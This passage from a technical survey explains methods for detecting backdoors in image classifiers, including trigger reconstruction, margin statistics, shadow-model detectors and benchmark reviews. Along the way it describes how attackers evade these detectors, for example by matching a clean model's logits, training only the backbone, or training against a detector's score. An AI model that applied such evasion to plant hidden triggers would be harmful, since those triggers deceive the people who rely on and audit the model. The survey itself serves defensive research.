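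Lv and colleagues' attack could defeat this step. The L₀ part of their training keeps the logits on pictures without the trigger close to the original model's, so the target's logit may not rise, and K-Arm would then discard the right class at the start. Shen and colleagues tried a similar attack on ten CIFAR-10 models by penalising high target logits on clean pictures. A moderate penalty reduced K-Arm's detection accuracy from 100% to 70%, but it also reduced the models' clean accuracy from 80.0% to 71.4%. Lv and colleagues' ImageNet models lost much less accuracy.

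K-Arm makes its final decision by comparing the smallest patch it finds with a fixed size. Shen and colleagues set that size to 300 for models from TrojAI, a US government competition in backdoor detection, and to 350 for ImageNet models. They had only seven clean ImageNet models, very few for learning how small a natural trigger can be in a large classifier.

K-Arm has one check for natural features. If it finds a small patch that turns cats into dogs, it also searches for one that turns dogs into cats. Two similar classes should be easy to confuse in both directions, whereas a backdoor normally works in only one. K-Arm applies this check only to backdoors with a single source class, on the assumption that natural features rarely cause confusion across many classes. A large model with natural triggers that work on most pictures would break that assumption.

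Both of these methods use gradients, which indicate how a small change to each pixel would affect the output, but some defenders can only submit pictures and read the results. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) designed *DeBackdoor* for them. The defender chooses a template, such as a patch of unknown position and colour, and the search starts from a random trigger of that kind. At each step, it changes the trigger slightly, adds it to a few clean pictures, runs the model on them, and keeps the change if the trigger works better. It sometimes keeps a worse version, mostly early on, to avoid settling on a trigger that small changes can't improve when a better one exists elsewhere.

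The attack success rate is a poor guide for such a search because most random triggers score zero. A trigger that raises the target's probability to 30% is closer to working than one that raises it to 1%, even if neither changes the model's answer. DeBackdoor therefore uses a smoothed version of the rate that rises with partial progress. The search depends on the attacker's trigger fitting one of the templates, and the verdict depends on clean models having no equally effective trigger of the same kind. A natural trigger in a large model would undermine the verdict, as it does for Neural Cleanse.

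### The largest lead over the other classes

MM-BD, Wang and colleagues' own detector, drops the patch and needs no clean pictures. For each class c, it starts from 30 pictures of random noise and adjusts their pixels to make this quantity as large as possible:

z_c − (the largest logit of any other class)

The test keeps the best of the 30 results as the class's maximum margin. The image that produces this margin doesn't need to look like a member of the class or like the attacker's trigger, and it usually won't. If overfitting has made the classifier's response to the trigger extreme, the search should find a larger margin for the target class than for any other.

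Suppose nine classes of a ten-class model have margins between 20 and 30, and the tenth has a margin of 70. MM-BD sets the largest aside and fits a Gamma distribution, a type of skewed curve for positive numbers, to the other nine. It then computes

p = 1 − H(r)^(K − 1)

where r is the largest margin, H(r) is the share of the fitted curve that lies below r, and K is the number of classes. It flags the model if p is below 0.05.

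The exponent corrects for the chance that the largest of many ordinary values will be fairly large, which Neural Cleanse's index does not. To be flagged, the largest margin has to lie above 99.43% of the curve with 10 classes, and above 99.995% with 1,000 classes. Only about one ordinary class in 19,500 would reach the second level. This is the right kind of correction, but it depends heavily on the far end of a curve that MM-BD fits to just 999 values. If the margins of clean ImageNet classes don't closely follow a Gamma distribution there, the p-value could be badly wrong in either direction.

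Wang and colleagues describe two ways a clean model could produce an outlier. If nearly all the pictures in a class share a feature, such as a logo in the corner, the model can overfit to it just as it would to a trigger. They call this an "intrinsic" backdoor and say that ruling it out in general is an open problem. A class with far more training pictures than the others can have a similar effect. Both problems have more chances to arise in a large photograph collection, and Wang and colleagues' main experiments use at most 200 classes.

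### Testing only the later layers

*FREEEAGLE* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) starts from how a backdoored model has to work internally. Its early layers extract features of both the trigger and the rest of the picture. Its later layers then have to give the trigger priority by weakening the features of the source classes and strengthening those of the trigger. As a slight side effect, the target class gets a bit more probability than the other wrong answers even when the trigger is absent, perhaps 0.01 instead of 0.00001. The form of the trigger shouldn't matter much in the later layers, because the early layers have already turned it into features.

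FreeEagle looks for this effect without using any pictures. It cuts the model at an intermediate layer, around the tenth in a large network. For each class, it starts with random numbers as that layer's input and adjusts them until the later layers confidently output the class. It does this twice and uses the average of the two results in place of a typical picture of the class.

FreeEagle then records how much probability the artificial features for each class give to every other class. For ten classes this makes a ten-by-ten table, and the average of a column shows how much probability one class receives from all the rest. The suspicion score is

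M = (v_max − Q₃) / (Q₃ − Q₁)

where v_max is the largest column average and Q₁ and Q₃ mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the averages. If Q₁ is 0.001, Q₃ is 0.003 and the largest average is 0.011, then M = 0.008 / 0.002 = 4. The table covers every pair of classes, so it can also reveal a backdoor that works only on one source class.

Similar classes can distort the score M. In a clean CIFAR-10 model, the features for "dog" give "cat" an unusually high probability. If a weak backdoor adds another high column, neither column stands out as clearly, and M can be lower than in a clean model. *FreeEagle* therefore treats a model as suspicious if M is far above or below a typical clean value, which is 1.0 for colour pictures and 1.5 for greyscale ones.

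Those two constants come from work on models with 10 to 43 classes, which have few naturally similar pairs. In a model with more than 100 kinds of dog, many columns could be high without a backdoor, and there is no obvious reason to expect a clean model's M to stay close to 1.0.

BARBIE, the detector of Zhang and colleagues, also works with features from a middle layer, but it makes classes compete in pairs. Take the features v_b for class b and v_k for class k, and mix them:

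(1 − β) · v_b + β · v_k

The *relative competition score* is the smallest β at which the model outputs class k. A score of 0.5 means that the two classes' features influence the output equally. A score of 0.65 means that the model outputs class b until class k's features make up 65% of the mixture.

Zhang and colleagues first measured this with real pictures on VGG-16 models trained on CIFAR-10. In a clean model, the averages were around 0.5. In a model with an ordinary patch backdoor, features from pictures carrying the trigger averaged 0.65, so they were unusually hard to override. When the attack used a different trigger for each picture, the target class was abnormal in the opposite direction, with an average of only 0.17, because each trigger's features had little effect outside their own picture.

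The actual detector has no pictures, so it computes two sets of features by optimisation, much as FreeEagle does. The first set makes the model confident in each class. The second also lowers the probability of the remaining classes, which is meant to bring out any backdoor features. BARBIE compares the two sets for every ordered pair of classes and summarises the scores with several indicators, including each class's average and the skewness of all the scores.

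These indicators have no universal cut-off, so the defender computes them for known clean models, widens the resulting ranges somewhat, and flags any model that falls outside. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues used 60 clean models for each dataset, with the same architecture and training data as the models under test, and chose the amount of widening separately for each dataset. Few defenders could assemble 60 matching clean models for a large ImageNet classifier. Public ImageNet models differ in architecture and training recipe, so ranges from one group may not hold for another. The number of pairs is also a burden at 1,000 classes, and Zhang and colleagues tested at most 200 classes.

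HTell goes as far back in the network as possible and tests only the head. Its reasoning starts from the formula for a linear head, zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ. Suppose the trigger changes a picture's features from h to h + δ. For the target class t to beat a rival class j by a margin Δ, the head must satisfy

(w_t − w_j) · (h + δ) + (b_t − b_j) > Δ

Separating the ordinary picture from the rest gives

(w_t − w_j) · h + [(w_t − w_j) · δ + (b_t − b_j)] > Δ

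If the picture really belongs to class j, the first term is normally negative. If it is −8 and Δ is 2, the part in square brackets has to be greater than 10. The same condition has to hold for every other rival class, on nearly every picture with the trigger.

The contribution of δ to the target's logit is

w_t · δ = ‖w_t‖ ‖δ‖ cos φ

where ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector and φ is the angle between the two. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that δ tends to be perpendicular to the features of clean pictures. This suggests that cos φ starts close to zero, so the trigger does little for the target class at first. Training can correct this by making w_t longer, by turning it towards δ, or by raising b_t. Any of these changes tends to give class t a larger share of the feature space, including parts that have nothing to do with the trigger. If so, random vectors should land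 in class t more often than they would in a clean head.

Suppose a random vector gives all ten classes of a clean model the same logit, so each has a probability of 10%. Adding 3 to the target's constant, b_t, raises the target's probability to 69%. In a 1,000-class model, the same change raises it from 0.1% to 2%. This increase is larger in relative terms, but a defender who used the threshold from the ten-class model would miss it. In one group of tests, Yu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.179 for a ten-class task and 0.081 for a 43-class task.

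HTell first passes 32 pictures of random noise through the backbone to measure the range of feature values. If the features are never negative, it draws random vectors with values between 0 and 1. If they can be negative, it usually draws from a bell curve centred on zero and wide enough to cover the observed range. It feeds the vectors to the head and averages the probability that each class receives. For one architecture, it uses a measure that gives more weight to a few strong responses. If the highest value passes the threshold, HTell flags the model and reports that class as the target.

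The test relies on a clean head responding fairly evenly to random vectors. A clean head with 1,000 classes might favour one class only because that class has a longer weight vector or a higher bias. Yu and colleagues handle differences between models by calibrating the threshold for each architecture, using 85 clean and 485 backdoored models in total. The test is therefore fixed only once the threshold has been set from example models. Their benchmark goes up to 200 classes, so a defender would need new examples to set the threshold for 1,000-class models.

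The reasoning also assumes that the attacker changed the head, but changing only the backbone is enough if δ ends up pointing towards w_t. When Yu and colleagues froze the head and trained only the backbone, HTell detected only 10.7% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 models and 5.0% of those trained on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. The models' clean accuracy fell by less than a point on average. Feeding in the random vectors one block earlier brought detection back to around 90%. But an attacker who starts from someone else's finished classifier can freeze any number of layers that leaves enough to learn the trigger, and the defender doesn't know where the frozen part begins.

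### Using pictures from outside the task

Mirzaei and colleagues' detector, TRODO, tests how a model responds to unfamiliar inputs instead of comparing classes with one another. They argue that a backdoor distorts the boundaries between classes and leaves "blind spots", where the model is confident about inputs that don't resemble its training data. In a preliminary experiment, they added real triggers to unrelated inputs such as random noise, and backdoored models became much more confident about them than a clean model did. A defender doesn't have the trigger, so TRODO searches for small changes to such inputs that have the same effect.

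TRODO-Zero, the version for defenders with no data from the task, uses photographs from Tiny ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes. It distorts them so heavily that they should no longer resemble any class. For each distorted image, it records the model's highest class probability, then adjusts the pixels in ten steps to raise that probability, with a limit on the total change. The average increase is the suspicion score. An increase for any class counts, so the test can also respond to a backdoor with several target classes.

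Mirzaei and colleagues set the limit using a clean classifier, which they call a surrogate. The limit is the smallest change that raises the surrogate's average confidence to 0.5. For a ten-class surrogate that starts at about 0.1, this is an increase of 0.4. If a change of the same size raises a suspect model's confidence from 0.1 to 0.9, the suspect model scores 0.8, twice as high. They also use the surrogate to set the threshold, so that 50 clean scores would all fall below it with a probability of 95%.

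TRODO therefore depends on clean models reacting to small changes about as strongly as the surrogate does. This assumption may fail when the suspect model is much larger than the surrogate. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many pixels as one of 32 × 32, so the same limit on the total change allows less change per pixel, and the two models may have been trained very differently. TRODO's accuracy also depends on the choice of outside pictures. On CIFAR-10 models, it was right 96.8% of the time with photographs from a similar collection, but 78.7% of the time with greyscale pictures of clothing. Tiny ImageNet is an awkward choice for an ImageNet model because its classes come from ImageNet, so only the distortion makes its pictures differ from the model's training data.

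*DISTIL* (2025) returns to trigger reconstruction and adds a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little at each step. Optimising pixels directly can produce meaningless noise that happens to fool the classifier. The diffusion model is meant to steer the search towards patterns with some visual structure, which an attacker's trigger is more likely to have.

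For each ordered pair of source and target classes, DISTIL guides every step of the generator in the direction that increases

log(probability of the target class) − log(probability of the source class)

DISTIL also adds some random noise as it builds the pattern, and repeats the process until the classifier gives the pattern a probability of at least 90% for the target class. It then adds the pattern to other pictures and subtracts the average probability of the source class from that of the target class. The difference is the strength for that pair of classes, so averages of 0.05 and 0.85 give a strength of 0.80. The method flags the model if the strongest pair passes a threshold. On clean TrojAI models, the patterns were noise without clear structure and had little effect on other pictures.

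An ImageNet model has 999,000 ordered pairs of classes. Each pair would need at least one full run of the generator, so a defender would have to choose which ones to try. The clean patterns might also be less harmless than they were on TrojAI models, which classify invented traffic signs. If the target class is "goldfish", a generator that can draw realistic photographs may draw a goldfish. Adding that to other pictures could push even a clean classifier towards "goldfish", and the strength score would then measure how well the model recognises goldfish.

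## The view that detectors must learn from examples of backdoored models

In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the average size of the weights was so similar in backdoored and clean ResNet models from the TrojAI competition that a rule based on it did no better than guessing. We might have expected backdoored models to have larger weights, because they have to react strongly to a small pattern. The weights did carry some information about the backdoor, since a standard classifier trained on separate measurements of each block of weights was right about 64% of the time on models it had not seen.

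The basic argument for learned detectors is that if a backdoor's trace depends on the architecture, the task and the attack, nobody can write a single rule in advance for detecting it. A defender can instead make many models of the kind under suspicion, plant backdoors in half of them, and train a classifier to tell the backdoored models from the clean ones.

There is good evidence that the trace varies. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined the last layer of several backdoored CIFAR-10 models. In some, the target class had clearly larger weights than the other classes. In a ResNet-18 backdoored with a trigger blended into the picture, the weights looked more ordinary, but the target class had the highest constant (b_t in the formula for the head). An older detector that looks for an unusually high average weight caught every backdoored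 GoogLeNet trained on CIFAR-10 but failed on vision transformers trained on Tiny ImageNet. The researchers also found that the fixed thresholds of Neural Cleanse and MM-BD were no longer optimal when the architecture or dataset changed.

Their own detector uses 160 clean and 864 backdoored example models to choose the most useful of 62 measurements of the last layer. HTell and BARBIE also need example models to set their thresholds. So the two views differ mainly in how much of the test the examples determine.

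### Learning which pictures to show the model

Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, feed a suspect model up to ten artificial pictures and classify its logits. The hard part is finding pictures that clean and backdoored models respond to differently. The method starts with random pictures and feeds them to hundreds of example models, and a simple classifier predicts from the logits which models have a backdoor. Training then adjusts both the classifier and the pictures' pixels to make the predictions more accurate. With five pictures and 200 classes, the classifier receives 1,000 logits per model.

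Kolouri and colleagues think each pattern comes to combine many possible triggers, so a backdoored model is likely to respond to something in it. On small ResNets trained on Tiny ImageNet, five learned patterns gave an AUC of 0.94, while five images of random noise gave 0.50. The test models had different triggers from the training models. But when Hussein and colleagues ran the released code on the public Tiny ImageNet models, they got an average AUC of 0.74.

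Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced a similar method, MNTD, in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, and put more effort into covering different attacks. For each backdoored shadow model, they randomly chose the trigger's shape, position, pattern and transparency, the target class, and the share of training pictures to poison. They then jointly tuned ten pictures and a small neural network that takes the shadow models' outputs as input.

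The shadow models don't have to be good classifiers. Xu and colleagues gave the defender only 2% of the training data, so the clean CIFAR-10 shadow models were 39% accurate, compared with 61% for the clean models under test. MNTD still achieved an AUC of 0.92 for patch triggers on CIFAR-10 and 0.95 for triggers blended into the whole picture. It also detected some attacks missing from its training examples. Its AUC was 0.99 for CIFAR-10 models backdoored with Liu and colleagues' 2018 method, although it later failed on other data-free backdoors.

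An attacker with a copy of the detector can defeat the basic version by adding its suspicion score to the backdoored model's training loss. To counter this, Xu and colleagues give the detector's network secret random weights and tune only the pictures. Against attackers who knew the method but not the weights, this version had AUCs between 0.76 and 0.97, depending on the task and type of trigger.

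### How TRIGS works

Universal Litmus Patterns and MNTD test every model on the same images. TRIGS, a detector by Hussein and colleagues, generates new images for each model and learns to recognise the marks that a trigger leaves in them.

For every class, TRIGS synthesises one image that makes the class's logit as low as possible and one that makes it as high as possible. It starts from a random image x and adjusts the pixels for 200 steps to reduce

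± zᵢ(x) + λ₁ · (overall size of the pixel values) + λ₂ · (differences between neighbouring pixels)

The sign is plus for the minimising image and minus for the maximising one. The other two terms keep the image fairly smooth and its values moderate. Without them, the image could turn into noise with no useful pattern. The defender needs no photographs for this step.

An ImageNet model gives 2,000 images, each with red, green and blue channels. Those 6,000 channels would be hard for a classifier to handle, so TRIGS summarises them pixel by pixel. At each position, it computes 11 statistics across the images: the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, median, lower and upper quartiles, and four counts that form a coarse histogram. It does this for the minimising images, the maximising images, and both together, which gives 33 channels however many classes the model has.

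Suppose a ten-class model has a backdoor whose trigger is a white square in the corner (the numbers here are invented). At one corner pixel, the ten minimising images give 30 values. If most of these images contain part of the white square, the values might have a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 0.5 and 0.25 in a clean model. The summary keeps the position of this difference but not the classes that produced it, so TRIGS reports whether a model has a backdoor without naming the target class.

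The final step is ordinary image classification. A ResNeXt-50 convolutional network, with its first layer changed to accept 33 channels, learns to classify shadow models as clean or backdoored from their summaries.

Hussein and colleagues use the strength of the link between a trigger and its target class to explain why a trigger for "goldfish" can appear in an image made for "hen". The model has to classify any picture containing the trigger as "goldfish", so the trigger tends to lower the logits of all the other classes, including "hen". Drawing the trigger may therefore be the easiest way to produce an image that minimizes the "hen" logit. An image that maximizes this logit has to avoid anything that resembles the trigger, which can also leave a detectable pattern.

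In a 1,000-class model, 999 of the minimising images could therefore contain traces of the same trigger. This is an advantage over methods that look for one unusual class, because an outlier among 1,000 classes may be natural, but a mark that recurs across hundreds of unrelated classes needs a common cause. A clean model could also produce such a mark if a natural trigger lowers many of its logits.

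The experiments fit this explanation. In CIFAR-10 models with triggers in the corners, the marks are visible in the corners of the minimising images. A detector trained only on the minimising images had an AUC of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 models, compared with 0.60 for one trained only on the maximising images. The 33-channel summary did better, with AUCs of 0.99 on CIFAR-10 models and 1.00 on Tiny ImageNet models. Hussein and colleagues also tested TRIGS on their ImageNet vision transformers, where it outperformed the other detectors they ran.

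### When the shadow models don't match the suspect

In those tests, the shadow models had the same architecture and training process as the suspects. A real defender would usually have less data than the attacker and might not know how the attacker trained the model. Hussein and colleagues tested some of these differences on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 500 training pictures per class.

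The attacker had half of the training pictures, and the defender had between 4% and 10%, with no overlap. For each amount of defender data, the researchers trained 500 clean and 500 backdoored shadow models, all ResNet10s (a shortened ResNet-18). The suspect models were 200 ResNet10s and 200 VGG16s, half of them backdoored. Each backdoored model had its own random trigger of 8 × 8 pixels. The defender poisoned 5% of its pictures and the attacker 2%, because a backdoor is harder to plant reliably with a dataset as small as the defender's.

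When the shadow models and suspect models had the same architecture, 6% of the data, or 30 pictures per class, was enough for what Hussein and colleagues call excellent performance. When the shadow models were ResNet10s and the suspect models were VGG16s, the AUC was between about 0.8 and 0.9. That is still useful for ranking models, but a defender would have to accept many missed backdoors or many false alarms.

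The other two methods also did worse on unfamiliar architectures. Xu and colleagues trained MNTD on five architectures and tested it on a sixth, using models that distinguish dogs from cats in ImageNet. The AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.90 depending on which architecture they left out, but each test had only 32 suspect models. Kolouri and colleagues found that their method lost some sensitivity between VGG and ResNet models, and they recommend training on the suspect model's architecture. The user in the opening case could do this easily, because the downloaded file reveals the architecture.

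Hussein and colleagues also tried using fewer shadow models. With at least 8% of the data and matching architectures, 250 did nearly as well as 1,000, but performance could suffer with only 100.

These tests barely vary the attack. The attacker and the defender both planted backdoors by poisoning real training pictures with small random patches, and both used convolutional networks with 200 classes. The results are good evidence that the defender needs few pictures, but they don't show that a detector trained on one kind of backdoor will recognise another.

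### Calibrating with 28 models

Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) need far fewer examples in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* because they hold almost everything else fixed. They look for *semantic backdoors*, which have no added pattern. The attacker trains the model to assign a whole category of unrelated pictures to one class, for example by labelling fruit and vegetables as "horse".

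In their scenario, a consumer protection authority secretly orders a model from a company that trains models for customers. The authority chooses the data, architecture and training method, so it can train its own versions for comparison. It trains 14 clean models and 14 backdoored ones without knowing which backdoor the company might use.

To compare two models, the authority runs both on the same pictures. For each picture, it computes one minus the cosine similarity of the two models' logits. The distance between the models is the standard deviation of these values over all the pictures, and the suspect's score is its median distance from the clean models. The authority uses the 28 examples only to set the threshold, so the detector learns one number, while TRIGS's network learns millions of weights.

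Berta and colleagues measure success with

J = true positive rate − false positive rate

If the detector flags 13 of 14 backdoored models and 1 of 14 clean ones, J is 0.93 − 0.07 = 0.86. Guessing gives 0, and perfect detection gives 1. The researchers tested each model with a threshold set on the others. The table shows the results with ordinary test pictures and with whichever of five picture sets worked best. *Adversarial training* means training a model on pictures altered to fool it, which makes the model less sensitive to small changes.

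| Models | Classes | J with test pictures | J with the best set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Small vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-18, ten varied ImageNet classes | 10 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| The same, adversarial training | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-18, ten ImageNet dog breeds | 10 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
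| ResNet-18, faces | 100 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

These results are strong for such a small pool, but 28 models leave a lot of uncertainty. Even for a perfect score, the researchers' 95% confidence interval extends down to 0.80. The last column also slightly overstates performance, because an authority would have to choose its pictures before knowing which set works best. The method did worse on dog breeds and on the only task with 100 classes. An ImageNet classifier presents both difficulties, since it has 1,000 classes and many of them are similar.

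Berta and colleagues also tried an attack designed to evade the detector, in which the attacker trains the backdoored model to give nearly the same logits as a clean model on clean pictures, much as the L₀ part of Lv and colleagues' attack does. When these models were mixed with ordinary backdoored ones, J was only 0.39 with ordinary test pictures and a pool of 28 models. It rose to 0.68 when the authority used images generated from the suspect model. The generator searches for images that the model confidently assigns to a class but that differ from the real pictures in that class. For the backdoored "horse" class, it produced images that looked like fruit. Enlarging the pool to 180 models raised J only to 0.72.

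This comparison doesn't directly apply to a user with one downloaded classifier, who didn't order the model and may not know exactly how its developer trained it. Berta and colleagues estimate that even the authority needs about 100 times the resources required to train one model, partly because their best results need adversarial training. The authority can reuse the same pool as long as the task remains secret.

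### The cost of shadow models and the need to guess the attack

MNTD's 4,096 shadow models took about 14 hours to train on handwritten digits, at 12 seconds each. The finished detector could then check a suspect model in less than three milliseconds. This suits a website that has to check thousands of similar models, but the preparation takes a lot of computation for a user with only one model to check. Most users would be unable to train hundreds of ImageNet classifiers from scratch.

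The main reply is that defenders don't have to train models from scratch. Hussein and colleagues made all their ImageNet models from the same public checkpoint (a saved set of trained weights) of PyTorch's ViT-B/16, training each for one pass through 90% of the ImageNet training images. They gave the clean models the same extra training as the backdoored ones, so the detector couldn't succeed just by detecting that a model had been retrained.

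This takes much less compute, but the total is still large. The 1,000 models used to train the detector required 1,000 passes, or well over a billion picture presentations. TRIGS also makes 2,000 images for each model at 200 steps per image, which adds 400,000 updates per model. If 250 shadow models are enough for ImageNet, as they were for Tiny ImageNet, the compute falls by three quarters.

A defender could save more computing time by making shadow models with the attacker's own method. Lv and colleagues needed 72 minutes to backdoor an ImageNet transformer, so at that rate 250 shadow models would take one graphics card 300 hours, or 12.5 days. These shadow models would also resemble a model backdoored with unrelated pictures more closely than Hussein and colleagues' shadow models do, because Hussein and colleagues poisoned real ImageNet pictures to make theirs.

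Starting from the same checkpoint also makes the models easier to compare. Two networks trained from scratch can do the same job with their neurons in a different order, so a weight in one has no clear counterpart in the other. Networks retrained from one checkpoint mostly keep the original order. Huster and colleagues built a simple detector that relies on this shared order. It subtracts the public model's weights from the suspect's, selects the 1,000 most informative weights, multiplies each difference by a learned coefficient and adds the results. It generally needs about 50 example models per architecture. On TrojAI image classifiers retrained from standard public models, its AUC was 0.99 overall and 0.98 for the vision transformers. On vision transformers trained from scratch to recognise German traffic signs, the basic detector's AUC was only 0.44. Sorting the weights by size, which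 removes the effect of neuron order, raised this to 0.90.

A defender whose suspect model was trained on private images can still train a useful detector if similar public images exist. When Xu and colleagues trained the shadow models on ten Tiny ImageNet classes hand-picked for their similarity to those of CIFAR-10, MNTD's AUC on CIFAR-10 models was 0.83 for patch triggers and 0.94 for blended ones.

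Even when shadow models take less computation to make, the defender still has to decide which backdoors to put in them. In one TrojAI round on object detection, the test models had different triggers from the examples and came from a different distribution. The AUC of Huster and colleagues' detector fell to 0.52, while a competitor using a form of trigger reconstruction reached 0.93. Even a modest difference in triggers can reduce performance. When Kolouri and colleagues trained their patterns on traffic-sign models with 7 × 7 triggers and tested them on models with 5 × 5 triggers, the AUC was 0.83, compared with 0.88 to 0.96 in their main tests with five patterns.

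In more encouraging results, MNTD detected several attacks that were not in its training data. Huster and colleagues' detector, with sorted weights, reached AUCs of 0.83 to 1.00 on small classifiers of clothing when the trigger in the test models was new. But an attacker can choose a method after seeing which examples a public detector was trained on, and no set of shadow models can cover every possible method.

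Model size may also be a problem, at least for detectors that read the weights directly. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report on the TrojAI programme, that such detectors work best on small models and become much less effective on large ones, where trigger reconstruction did better. They attribute this to the room a large model has to spread a backdoor over many tiny changes. They add that larger models supply more measurements, so a detector needs more examples to learn which measurements matter. TRIGS may avoid some of this, because it looks at images that the model produces and its summary has 33 channels for a model of any size.

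A learned detector also gives the user less evidence to check. Trigger reconstruction produces a candidate pattern, which the user can paste onto ordinary pictures to see whether the model's answers change. The weight-based detectors that Reese and colleagues describe give only a probability that the model has a backdoor, and TRIGS's final score is also only a probability.

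## The view that detection cannot be relied on for pretrained models

Designers have mostly tested both fixed and learned detectors on small models they trained themselves. A user who downloads a classifier needs to know whether those results carry over to a model that somebody else trained on a large dataset. Sceptics think they don't, or at least that nobody has shown they do.

### A test on more than 30,000 models

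The most direct evidence for this view is *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models*, published in August 2026 at USENIX Security, a major computer security conference. The paper has seven authors from four institutions, including CISPA, a German research centre for information security. The first author is Quan Zhao of Xi'an Jiaotong University.

Researchers built a benchmark of more than 30,000 models covering common backdoor attacks. Detectors that need no clean samples and make no assumptions about the attack failed on most of the pretrained models. The researchers then improved the detectors, but serious weaknesses remained.

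A detector can fail by missing backdoors or by raising false alarms. The researchers warn of "a false sense of security", which suggests they mostly mean missed backdoors, since constant false alarms wouldn't make anyone feel safe. But the abstract doesn't include detection or false alarm rates, or list the architectures, attacks or detectors in the benchmark.

This makes it hard to tell what causes the failures. A "pretrained model" could be an ImageNet classifier with all 1,000 classes, or an ImageNet backbone with a new head for ten classes. If most of the 30,000 models are of the second kind, the study shows that a pretrained backbone causes trouble by itself, but shows little about the effect of having many classes. The benchmark's size suggests small tasks. Lv and colleagues needed 72 minutes to backdoor one ImageNet transformer, and at that rate 30,000 models would take a single graphics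 card about four years. A well-equipped laboratory could manage that, but small tasks would need much less computation.

The result is also stronger evidence against fixed tests than against learned detectors. The researchers set out to examine methods that make no assumptions about the attack, but a method like TRIGS does make them, because it learns from shadow models containing particular kinds of backdoor.

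The researchers still propose a new data-free detector, based on *convergence speed*, which they call a side-channel signal. In computer security, a side channel is incidental behaviour that reveals hidden information, such as the time an operation takes. Convergence speed normally means how quickly an optimisation settles on an answer. Many data-free detectors run one optimisation per class and look only at the final result, such as the size of a patch or margin. A detector could also count the steps. If the search for "hen" succeeds after 12 steps and the searches for other classes take about 60 (invented numbers), "hen" is suspicious even if all the final results look alike. Shen and colleagues' K-Arm already used a similar signal, favouring searches in which the patch was shrinking quickly, but only to decide which search to continue.

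That example is one plausible way to use the signal, but the abstract doesn't give enough detail to confirm that the new detector works this way. The researchers report that the detector outperforms existing methods, which means little if those methods fail on most pretrained models. They also used the signal to find the cause of the remaining weaknesses, and they still conclude that detection "requires further exploration". The study is therefore good evidence against relying on the data-free detectors available at the time, but weaker evidence about what a better detector could do.

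### What researchers have tested their defences on

Failures on pretrained models would be less surprising if researchers had rarely tested defences on such models. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025, nearly all at nine leading conferences. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST (small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of the papers used the 1,000-class ImageNet.

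In their conclusion, Abad and colleagues state the first figure more strongly, writing that 73% of defences use *only* MNIST or CIFAR-10. This is probably a slip, because they also found that most defences were tested on three datasets. The figure is still striking without "only", but many of the papers that tested on CIFAR-10 could also have tested on something harder.

The figures also cover every kind of defence. Nearly 60% of the defences work on a finished model, including methods that remove backdoors or screen incoming pictures. The review gives no separate ImageNet figure for detectors as defined here, so we can't tell whether the figure for detector papers is higher or lower than the overall 20%.

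Some of the other counts matter for large classifiers too. Only about 5% of the papers report how long the defence takes to run, which is a serious omission for a method that repeats a search for every class. Researchers mostly tested on networks from the ResNet family, and the newest of the five most popular attacks dates from 2021. About 58% of the papers consider an attacker who knows about the defence and tries to evade it. (That is a lot more than "almost never", which is how Abad and colleagues describe such tests in their introduction.)

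Because a lack of tests on ImageNet doesn't show that the defences fail there, Abad and colleagues ran 15 defences themselves on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using four architectures, including ViT-B/16. The table gives the ImageNet results for six of the defences when the attacker had poisoned 1% of the training pictures. Without a defence, clean accuracy was between 64% and 82%, and the three attacks that worked on ImageNet had average success rates between 48% and 91%, depending on the attack and architecture.

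| Defence | What it works on | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Sift | Training data | 70.8% | 0.2% |
| CBD | Training process | 32.7% | 27.8% |
| NAD | Finished model | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| I-BAU | Finished model | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| BadExpert | Incoming pictures | 76.8% | 57.3% |
| Scale-Up | Incoming pictures | 19.6% | 84.7% |

Only Meta-Sift did well, but it looks for a clean subset of a poisoned training set, so it cannot help someone who has downloaded a finished classifier without its training data. The two methods that try to repair a finished model ruined it. BadExpert kept the model accurate but stopped too few triggers.

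These numbers probably make the defences look worse than they are. Abad and colleagues ran every method with its default settings, and they acknowledge that they may well have underestimated several methods as a result. NAD is probably one of these. Its 0.1% accuracy suggests that the models give every picture the same answer, and the 50% attack success rate would fit if that answer was the target class for half of the models. Poor settings seem a more likely explanation than a backdoor that is especially hard to remove, though a user who relied on the defaults would have the same problem. Other methods didn't finish, because they ran past the time limit or needed more than 300 GB of memory.

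Two of the five attacks had success rates below 2% on ImageNet, even without a defence. The other three poison real training pictures, so the experiments don't cover backdoors planted with unrelated pictures.

None of the six methods in the table decides whether a model has a backdoor. Abad and colleagues did test three detectors that do, Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN, on ten models they had poisoned, using only MNIST and CIFAR-100. The detectors caught successful attacks of two kinds, including Gu and colleagues' patch attack, but missed a newer one called Narcissus, in which the poisoned pictures keep their correct labels. The review's experiments therefore show that several ways of *removing* a backdoor fail on ImageNet, but not whether detection also fails there.

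### A proof that no detector can catch every backdoor

Some sceptics argue that detection has a more fundamental problem than poor testing. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove that no detector can work against every possible backdoor, at least for data as varied as photographs.

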